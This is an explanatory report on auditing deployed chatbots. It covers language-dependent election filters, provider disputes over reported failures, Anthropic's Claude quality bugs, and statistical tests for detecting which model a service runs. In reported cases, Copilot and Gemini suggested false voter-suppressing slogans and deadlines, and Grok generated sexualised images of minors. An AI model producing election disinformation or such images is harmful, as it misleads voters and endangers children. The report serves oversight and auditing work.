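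OpenAI told WIRED that free users preferred the ordinary chat experience. An anonymous source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models were slow to answer. If the source is right, the drop in daily users contributed to OpenAI's decision to make a change that also removed a safeguard. OpenAI may have been right that the new default model no longer needed the safeguard, but outsiders could not easily check this.

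### Copilot's election filter

The best-documented difference between languages comes from a filter on election questions. In spring 2024 the research group AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked chatbots for campaign strategies for the European Parliament election. Microsoft's Copilot suggested discouraging voters with false slogans, including the claim that the EU wanted to ban "our cheese". Microsoft and Google responded by making their chatbots decline questions about elections.

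On 17 and 18 July 2024, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested how well Copilot's new restriction worked, as reported in *Chatbots*. They wrote 50 questions about the European election and 50 about the American one, and asked each question twice in each of ten languages. Every request came from a Dutch internet address, so the user's country could not explain any differences in the results.

| Language of the question | Blocked, European election | Blocked, American election |
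|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |

Copilot gave the same sentence whenever it declined to answer, and the web page's code marked that sentence as a disclaimer rather than an ordinary answer. This is strong evidence of a filter outside the model. The filter also seemed to react to particular words. In a test that changed only the name of the election, it blocked 98% of questions containing "US presidential" and 84% of those with just "US".

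Checkers who translated a German report into English would have triggered this filter. On average, Copilot answered about 36 of the 50 German questions about the European election, compared with five of the English ones. If it had given a German voter false information about the election, an English-speaking checker would probably have seen only the stock sentence and might have concluded that Copilot did not answer such questions at all.

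Moving from the app to the API could have the opposite effect. Google's Gemini blocked 98 of 100 election questions on its website, but three Gemini models accessed through the API blocked none of ten English prompts about election campaigns. One model suggested spreading false claims about registration deadlines. The two tests used different prompts, but Gemini's website had earlier refused all ten campaign prompts.

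Copilot's filter changed within three months. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second test at that point, using the European questions in four languages. Copilot blocked only 30% of the questions in English, 28% in Polish, and about 30% in both Dutch and Romanian. The blocking rates had become more equal across languages, as the researchers had recommended, but mainly because English and Polish had lost most of their protection.

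The researchers found this change by chance. In July they had used software to send the questions, but this time they repeated them by hand. That may explain some of the fall from 90% to 30%, but probably not all of such a large drop. Other evidence suggests that Microsoft was adjusting Copilot in these months. AlgorithmWatch, another group that audits algorithms, tested several companies' chatbots on the German state elections of 1 September 2024 and reported problems to the companies. When it tested the chatbots on the Brandenburg election of 22 September, it saw changes in Microsoft's answers but not in the other companies'.

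### The war in Ukraine in different languages

Other audits have found differences between languages without finding the cause. In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots 28 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about common Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha. They asked the questions in October 2023 and again in May 2024, always from the University of Bern's network and in a new chat for each question.

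All three chatbots improved in English. Perplexity went from 61% accurate answers to 96%, Copilot rose by 18 percentage points to 64%, and Google's chatbot rose by 11 points to 75%. But Google's chatbot got worse in the other languages. Someone who tested only in English in May 2024 could have reported that Google had fixed a problem while Ukrainian speakers were seeing more of it.

These percentages need some caution because they are based on only 28 questions. Each answer counts for 3.6 percentage points, and Google's improvement in English amounts to three more correct answers. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots' answers on the war varied substantially by chance. Perplexity's improvement of ten answers is much harder to attribute to chance. Google also replaced its Bard chatbot and the model behind it with Gemini between the two rounds, so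 its two results come from different products.

More recent studies also find that language matters. In January 2026 the research project Policy Genome published a test of six models from Western, Russian and Chinese companies. Its founder, Samokhodskyi, reports in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation or propaganda. The test had only seven questions, enough to reveal a large difference but not to measure it precisely. Samokhodskyi also writes in the Kyiv Independent that Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, told Russian-speaking users that Ukraine had started the war.

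Gaps in the available information could also explain differences of this sort, without any filter or router. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that such gaps, rather than manipulation of the models, lead chatbots to refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation. If reliable pages on a subject are scarce, a chatbot that searches the web may rely on bad ones. The shortage can be worse in some languages than in others, so the same model with the same instructions could give a sound answer in English and a misleading one in Russian.

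*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looked at language alongside other sources of variation. Its authors ran four small tests, which they call probes:

- The first concerned answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing. A tester who counts only refusals would miss them.
- The second compared DeepSeek V3 at different *endpoints*, the addresses through which software reaches a model, and found that its behaviour varied.
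- The third varied the language within a single deployment, and behaviour again varied.
- The fourth repeated prompts over 30 days with the random element of sampling removed, and found variation over time.

The language probe rules out the possibility that the tester used different hosting companies for different languages. But a single deployment can contain a filter that works better in English, or a router. The authors conclude that they cannot attribute the variation to a particular mechanism, because they reviewed documents from 13 providers and found none that publicly links its running system to a specific evaluated version.

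None of these studies shows a provider choosing a model by the user's language. There is good evidence that Copilot had a filter that worked unevenly across languages. The ICML probe and the audits about Ukraine establish only that behaviour depended on language. A provider could easily build a router that took language into account, and outsiders might not notice, but getting a different answer in translation is not enough to show that one exists.

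### Country and age

The most obvious difference between countries is whether a service is available at all. When Lipphardt and colleagues connected to eight commercial models from 12 countries, OpenAI's models were unavailable from China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, while DeepSeek was available from all 12. The researchers used *virtual private networks* (VPNs), which make a request appear to come from another place, and checked each address in a location database. This was a sensible precaution, given the trouble Hannak and colleagues had with Google and their machines in Virginia.

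Differences in which models are available can distort a comparison between countries. Russia had the highest overall rate of refusals and evasive or hedged answers, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But only DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered requests from the Russian address. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most cautious of the models tested, and GPT-4.1, the least cautious, was not available there. Russia's average could therefore have been high even if the user's location had no effect on any model's answers.

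Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash refused, evaded or hedged in response to statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The differences are too large to be due to chance alone. Google may have had stricter rules for India, but a different configuration in a nearby data centre could have the same effect, as could an update to the preview model between one country's tests and another's. The researchers sent each query once from each place and used only the API, so the study does not show what users of the Gemini app would have seen.

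The election restrictions of 2024 are sometimes hard to classify, because a company may introduce a rule for one country's election and apply it elsewhere. Copilot's filter seems to have depended mainly on the words in the question. It blocked almost every English question about the American election that was sent from a Dutch address.

Providers can also vary safeguards by both age and country. OpenAI's protections for under-18s depend on its judgement of a user's age, and in September 2025, according to The Decoder, it planned stricter checks with official documents only in certain regions. An adult might therefore have to prove their age in one country but not in another. If the provider estimates age partly from how someone has used the service, it has little evidence for judging a checker's new account.

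The woman in Berlin and the checker in Boston could separate some of these causes if each sent the fasting prompt many times in both languages. If both got a dangerous plan in German and neither got one in English, the language would be the likely reason, though they would still not know whether the model, a filter or a router was responsible. If she got the plan in both languages and he got it in neither, the reason could be her country or her account. She could then repeat the test from the same account through an American VPN, and a changed result would point to the country.

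## What happened when outsiders reported failures?

If the woman in Berlin publishes her fasting plan, journalists will probably ask the provider about it. The provider has better evidence than anyone else, because it may still have a log of the conversation and a record of the configuration that produced the answer. It might reply that it could not reproduce the answer, that it has fixed the fault, or that she tested the wrong product. These replies are different claims and need different evidence, though all of them can sound like denials.

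A provider's statement that it could not reproduce a failure is weak evidence against a report unless the provider also says how many times it tried and whether it used the configuration that answered the user. A failed attempt on a changed system barely counts against the report. Logs are better evidence. If the provider keeps complete records and finds no such conversation in the user's account, the user's screenshot is probably a forgery. If it finds the conversation, that confirms the answer was real without anyone having to reproduce it.

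A provider that says "we have fixed it" normally concedes that there was a fault, and it also claims that the new configuration fails less often than the old one. To support this claim, it could publish what it changed and when, along with the results of running the same prompts, and some paraphrases, on both configurations. If the old one gave a dangerous plan in 30 of 100 tries and the new one in none of 100, the new failure rate is probably below 3%. Once the old configuration is out of service, only the provider can make this comparison.

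When a provider says a tester used the wrong product, it usually means that the tester used the API and the chat app would have answered differently. Anyone can check this by sending the same prompts to both at the same time and publishing both sets of results. Even if the provider is right, the report is still true of the API, which other companies may have built into their own products.

### Google's AI Overviews

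In May 2024 Google gave all its American users AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown with the search results. About a week later, people were sharing screenshots in which Google recommended eating a rock a day or putting glue on pizza. Quartz also described a viral answer that suggested suicide to a depressed user.

Google replied on 30 May with *AI Overviews*, a blog post by Liz Reid, one of its vice presidents. Reid confirmed some of the reports. She wrote that before the screenshots spread, hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and that one of the few websites addressing the question had republished satire. The glue answer, she wrote, came from a discussion forum. But she also wrote that many screenshots were fake, and that dangerous results about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars "never appeared". She did not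 go through the screenshots one by one, so readers cannot be certain that she was denying the answer Quartz described.

"Never appeared" is a much stronger claim than "we could not reproduce it", because it covers every search anyone had made. Google could have supported the claim by explaining how it had searched its records, but the post did not. The denial still deserves some weight, because a screenshot of a search page is easy to forge and Google admitted to other embarrassing answers in the same post.

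Reid encouraged people who came across the alarming screenshots to run the searches themselves. By then this was a poor test, because Google had already made more than a dozen technical changes, including showing summaries for fewer health questions and drawing less on satire and forum posts. Someone who ran one of the searches on 31 May would probably have seen nothing alarming, whether the screenshot was forged or Google had just fixed the fault.

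Google also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. The figure covers material that Google classes as harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so it does not measure how often the summaries were wrong.

A similar dispute began in January 2026, when the Guardian reported misleading health advice in AI Overviews. According to Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice*, one summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which contradicts nutritional guidance for those patients and could raise their risk of dying. Search Engine Journal reported that another summary listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of a cancer charity called "completely wrong information".

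Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. The Irish Examiner reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google did not deny that its disclaimers were missing when users first received medical advice. Cropping can mislead, but a screenshot without the warning could still show exactly what a user saw first. Google could have resolved each case by publishing the whole page beside the cropped image.

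On Sunday 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google had stopped showing summaries for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. The summaries had given numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with an abnormal result might have thought they were healthy. When the Guardian reworded the question as "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range", summaries still appeared. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that TechCrunch tried the reworded versions several hours after the story came out and got no summaries. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found none for the two original questions on the Tuesday.

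The Guardian and TechCrunch searched for the same words a short time apart and got different results, and both reports were probably accurate. Google most likely extended the removal after the article appeared. However, a search does not always produce a summary, so a few tries cannot rule out chance. A Google spokesperson told the Guardian, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search", as quoted in Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*.

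The spokesperson added that Google's clinicians had reviewed the queries and judged that in many cases the information was not inaccurate, iAfrica reported. Google had already stopped showing summaries for two of the questions. Removing those summaries is compatible with defending the information, because a correct range can still mislead a patient if the summary doesn't say whom it applies to. But outsiders can't tell whether Google removed the summaries because it thought they were wrong or because they had attracted bad publicity.

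Removing a summary also doesn't fix the system that generated it. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) points out that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases. Users could still ask AI Mode, a separate Google product, the same questions. In some cases the first search result was now the Guardian's article about the removal, so if Google had restored the summaries the next day, they might have drawn on different pages.

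### Grok's images

In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to stop them.

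The restrictions that followed depended on the user's account type and country. They made the claim "we have fixed it" hard to test, because restricting access can leave the model unchanged. A paying user may still get an image that a free user is refused, and so may someone across the border from a country with a block. Grok is also available both on the social network X and in its own app, and a safeguard in one may not exist in the other. A tester would have to try eight combinations to cover free and paying accounts, countries with and without a block, and both apps. Two journalists who each tried a different combination could honestly give opposite reports on whether the fault was gone.

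Retesting the most serious part of the report is also illegal in many countries, because producing a sexualised image of a child is a crime there even if the purpose is to check a safeguard. Journalists can use photographs of consenting adults instead, but a filter may treat adults and children differently. A retest with adults can show that some safeguards are weak, but it can't show whether xAI has fixed the original fault.

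Regulators therefore depend more on xAI's records than in the other cases. They may want to know when the company learned of the fault and whether it was in the model, a filter or the rules about who could use the feature. If xAI kept a dated history of its configurations, a saved image with the time of the request would help it find the configuration that produced the image. Without that history, nobody could show that the version xAI corrected was the one that had failed.

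### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong about a stated fact. It also reports that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

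According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web. Microsoft responded to the same test by saying it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic had grounds for its objection. Its *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, described the company's preparations for the midterms. One was a banner on Claude.ai that, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration*, sends people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. A tester who reads only the API's text output will not see the banner.

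A banner doesn't correct the chatbot's answer, so if it was the main safeguard missing from the API, Claude's text should have been about equally wrong in both places, as the nonprofit found. Web users would still have been safer, because some of them would have followed the link. If the web version also had different instructions or searched the web more often, its text should have been more accurate than the API's. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by scoring the text separately from the whole page. A separate count of refusals is also necessary, because a safeguard that makes a chatbot decline more questions lowers the number of errors without improving any of the answers.

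How much the nonprofit's comparison shows depends on how many answers it collected. Suppose Claude's error rate was 33% through the API and half that on the web. The researchers would have needed about 105 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 20 answers from each, they could easily have missed it and called the results comparable. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the 105 should be spread over many questions.

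Providers made the same objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that on 25 January, more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models through their APIs and judged about half the answers inaccurate. All five models failed to say that Texas bans campaign hats at polling stations. A spokesman for Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers. Meta had sent the same questions to Meta AI, its consumer chatbot, and said most answers directed users to state election authorities.

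Meta was right that the test did not measure its consumer chatbot, and it was sensible to run the same questions there. But Meta reported how often the chatbot referred users elsewhere, while the experts had judged whether the answers were accurate. An answer can link to the right authority and still give a false deadline. Calling the test "meaningless" was also too strong, because two public services, Perplexity Labs and Poe, were using Llama 2. Some of their users could have received the kind of answers the experts had rated.

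Google and Anthropic also told Proof News that their APIs could behave differently from their chatbots. In mid-February, after the test, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up for election questions and explained that it would not appear through the API. The company said it was exploring a similar redirect for developers. More than two years later, Anthropic still cited safeguards that the API might lack.

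Another test from 2026 provides some independent evidence. In June, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models about voting rules in ten states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the ordinary questions in English accurately and completely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 64%. The ranking agrees with the nonprofit's, but Claude's error rates in the two tests are not comparable because the institute also marked answers down for omitting important details.

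The institute tested five of the six models through APIs and warned that these might lack the safeguards of consumer apps. It tested the sixth, Meta's Muse Spark, by hand in the consumer app. Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, so a consumer app does not guarantee good answers. This result doesn't show how much the app's safeguards helped, because nobody asked Muse Spark the same questions without them. The researchers also asked each question only once, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

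Even a test on the web may not match what a particular voter sees. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how election answers vary between users. The researchers told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

Nobody can now repeat the October test under the same conditions. The election took place on 3 November, so a question about the next registration deadline has a different correct answer, and a web search returns different pages. A good result from Copilot in December would be consistent with Microsoft's claim to have improved it, but would not show that Copilot had answered well in October. Microsoft could support its claim by publishing the date of the change and the error rates on the same questions just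 before and after.

### Claude in August and September 2025

The last two cases concern answer quality rather than safety. They are useful because Anthropic investigated both internally and published its findings.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Some accused Anthropic of degrading the model on purpose to save money. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic admitted that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more affected after 29 August. The notice also described a second bug affecting Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. On 12 September, Anthropic added that the second bug had affected Opus 3 too (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published a full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug began.

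InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that Anthropic had found. The first sent some requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on some servers that corrupted the choice of tokens in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a hidden fault in a *compiler*, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware.

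The misrouting was also sticky. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose that the router misdirects 16% of requests and that every misdirected request gets a noticeably bad answer. If the router chose afresh each time, someone who tried ten times would see no fault only 17% of the time:

$$(1-0.16)^{10} \approx 0.17$$

If the first choice determined the other nine, 84% of users would see no fault and 16% would get ten bad answers in a row. After repeated testing, one user would be certain that Claude was broken and another equally certain that it was fine.

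Anthropic's phrase "a small percentage" of requests also gave little idea of how many people were affected. By the company's later count, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Both statements can be true, because if 1% of messages were misrouted independently, about 30% of people who sent 36 messages each would have had at least one misrouted. Sticky routing lowers the number of people affected but gives each of them more bad messages. Providers should therefore report the share of users affected by a fault as well as the share of requests.

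Anthropic's own tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchange that had gone wrong. These limits protect users' privacy, which is a good reason for a provider to be slow to confirm a report. Someone who reports a fault can give engineers access by submitting the conversation to the provider as well as publishing it.

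The complaints about quality were right, but the accusation that Anthropic degraded its models deliberately is unconfirmed. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The three bugs explain the complaints without any such policy, but outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claim. Users also can't find out whether a particular bad answer from that August came from a bug or from chance, unless Anthropic still has a record of the server that produced it.

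### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had found that long thinking made the program look frozen. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.
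- On 26 March, it tried to save time and money when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again at every later turn, and Claude lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added the word limits to the system prompt that it withdrew four days later. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

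The dates imply that someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 with the default settings had five configurations in less than seven weeks.

| Dates in 2026 | Default configuration with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort; reasoning lost after an idle hour |
| 7 to 9 April | High effort; reasoning lost after an idle hour |
| 10 to 15 April | High effort, with neither fault |
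| 16 to 20 April | High effort; word limits in the system prompt |

The changes also affected users differently. Those who had set the effort to high themselves were unaffected by the first change, and those who never left a session idle did not encounter the bug. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and that at first it could not easily distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its tests initially reproduced the problems.

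Two unrelated experiments then made the forgetting bug harder to find. One tested how the server queued messages and ran only inside the company, so employees were not using quite the same system as customers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most sessions on the command line, the text window in which many programmers run Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, although they had the source code, the server records and a stream of complaints.

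In early April, Anthropic could truthfully have replied that it could not reproduce the forgetfulness, even though the users were right. An outsider who opened a new session and pasted in a user's last message would also have missed the bug, because it appeared only after an idle hour. A useful report would have included the length of any break along with the usual details. Anthropic thanked the users who had submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said that these had ultimately allowed it to find the faults.

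The two Claude cases also show why no single product can serve as a control for the others. The API was unaffected in April 2026, but in August 2025 some of the faults were in the servers behind it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* says that apparent declines in a model often come from the surrounding tools or infrastructure. Both cases fit this pattern, but we know their details because Anthropic found causes and published them. Complaints that lead to no discovery rarely produce such a report, so these cases can't show how often users who complain are right.

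Safety failures can also be hard to reproduce. A filter can fail on only one type of server, and a model can give dangerous advice only late in a long conversation or after a break. If such a bug affected a chatbot's advice about fasting, the provider's staff might try the prompt in good faith on an internal version and see nothing wrong.

These cases are probably easier than most safety reports in other ways too. Programmers use Claude Code all day, notice when its work gets worse, and can test its code by running it. Thousands of them may encounter the same bug in a week. A user who is pleased with a dangerous fasting plan won't complain, so the provider may receive only one report, from a relative or a journalist. But providers automatically monitor for some kinds of harmful content, which can reveal a fault that no user reports.

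After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, and to gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. Staff using the public version would have avoided the internal queuing experiment, which made the bug harder to find, but the display change would still have hidden the bug in most command-line sessions. Gradual releases will expose fewer people to a fault, so fewer people will be able to confirm it.

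## Can an outsider prove which system was tested?

Outsiders who test a service can often show that it has changed, but without the provider's help they can rarely show which configuration gave a particular answer. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code, it had dated records of the changes it had made, while its users had little more than the model's name on the screen.

### Names and codes from the provider

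An API response usually includes the model's name, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this name is only the provider's assertion. None of the nine providers they examined gives outsiders a way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name match those in a safety report. Providers disclose even less about their chat apps, since none of the nine says which dated snapshot its chatbot is using.

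Some of OpenAI's API responses also include a more detailed label, a short code called system_fingerprint. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the documentation as saying that the code "represents the backend configuration that the model runs with". Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, tells developers to use the code to monitor backend changes. The forum post describes an attempt to log these codes in which four requests to the same model returned two different ones.

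Ristea and Mavroudis made the same check on a much larger scale. From 11 March to 10 May 2026 they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100. Every request came from the same American account and used the same seed and a temperature of zero. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in all.

| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
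| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

Even the dated snapshots had dozens of codes. The chance that two randomly chosen requests share a code is at most the most common code's share of all requests, so two requests to the steadiest snapshot would match less than 19% of the time, and two requests to gpt-4.1 less than 8% of the time. The code therefore does not make a model name refer consistently to one system.

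A different code does not necessarily mean different behaviour. OpenAI presumably runs each model on many servers, which may differ in their hardware or software version, and it does not publish exactly what makes the code change. If it installed a faster version of the serving software on a third of its machines, those machines might return a new code but give the same advice about fasting. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes but did not report whether the answers differed. Behaviour might also change while the code stays the same, because OpenAI does not promise that a new filter or routing rule will change the code.

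The codes did show which snapshot one alias pointed to. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says that the alias pointed to the August snapshot. But OpenAI now marks the field containing these codes as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

### Asking the chatbot what it is

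Anyone can ask a chatbot which model it is, even in a chat app. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models such questions 500 times each. The models could give a family name and a developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind", but fewer than 5% of their answers were right when the questions were about details such as the number of parameters.

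A system prompt can also change how a model identifies itself. The researchers told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were "LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. A chatbot's answer about itself may just repeat what the provider wrote in the system prompt.

A false answer can still help to reveal a change, as Claude Sonnet 5's shifting cutoff date did in Vasilyev's study.

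### Comparing two sets of answers

Testers have to check whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call a *two-sample test*. They can't rely on a service returning exactly the expected text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to companies that host two open models, with random sampling turned off, and the text never exactly matched the output of the researchers' own copies.

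Suppose a tester asks for the ten-day fasting plan ten times on Monday and ten times on Friday. Nine of Monday's answers include a warning to see a doctor, but only three of Friday's do. The tester can apply a permutation test, as Vasilyev did, by shuffling the 20 answers into two piles of ten. Of the 184,756 possible ways to divide them, 3,652 give a split of nine to three or a more uneven one:

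$$\frac{3{,}652}{184{,}756} \approx 0.02$$

A difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the system had stayed the same, so the tester has fairly good evidence of a change.

Counting warnings misses every other difference between the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole texts by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. They then calculate a distance between set *A* and set *B*:

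$$D = \text{agreement within } A + \text{agreement within } B - 2 \times \text{agreement between } A \text{ and } B$$

Suppose a tester gets the answers "see a doctor" and "see your doctor" on Monday, and "drink more water" and "drink more tea" on Friday. Compared word by word, Monday's answers match at two positions and so do Friday's, but no Monday answer matches a Friday answer at any position. The distance is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. If the same system had written all the answers, they would match about as often across days as within a day, and the distance would be close to zero. The tester again shuffles the answers to see how large a distance chance can produce.

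Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some added hidden watermarks to their text. Others had undergone *quantization*, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory and money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an alteration about three times in four.

In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. They set a strict threshold, so false alarms are unlikely to explain more than a few of the eleven. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and on one task its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. No audit cost more than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all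 passed. The paper discloses his role and says that none of the companies learned of the research before publication.

An endpoint can fail the test without being worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The test also doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantization, a wrong setting or something else.

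The provider of a closed model such as GPT-6 doesn't publish its weights, so outsiders can only compare the service's current answers with ones they collected earlier. Answers collected in March can show that the service has changed since then, but not whether the March version was the one covered in the provider's safety report.

Cai and colleagues found that the same kind of test was much weaker. On smaller models, it caught quantization less than 20% of the time. It did better on a larger model, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. The researchers also trained software to recognise a model's style, but it could not tell quantized models from the originals. Earlier research had used the same approach to tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time.

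A router that sends one request in five to another model returns a mixture of answers from both. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a method for auditing such mixtures. The method uses a small pilot to predict how many queries an audit will need, then estimates from the returned text alone what share of requests went to the other model. In an A/B test with sticky assignment, each account stays on one version, so a tester should compare accounts separately, because pooling their answers would dilute the difference between versions.

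Testers can also repeat the comparison automatically. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a service 800 very short requests every few hours. It turns the answers into embeddings and compares them with a baseline set, adding up the evidence over successive checks to detect small but lasting changes. In controlled trials with hourly checks, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The trials did not include changes to system prompts or filters.

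In November 2025 a monitor checked Kimi K2, an open model that several companies host, for changes. It found none at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check at DeepInfra registered a change. In December the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it did not mean that Parasail had replaced the model.

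### Watching a single token

A tester who sees only the chosen token needs many answers to detect a small change. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 50% of the time and an update raises that to 51%. A tester counting replies would need about 39,000 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some APIs make this much easier by reporting the *log probability* of each of the most likely tokens, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that the model will pick that token. In this example, the log probability of "Yes" would rise from −0.693 to −0.673.

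Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send just the letter "x" and ask for one token in return. The reported values fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so they average each token's value over many requests before comparing two periods:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens that the API reported.

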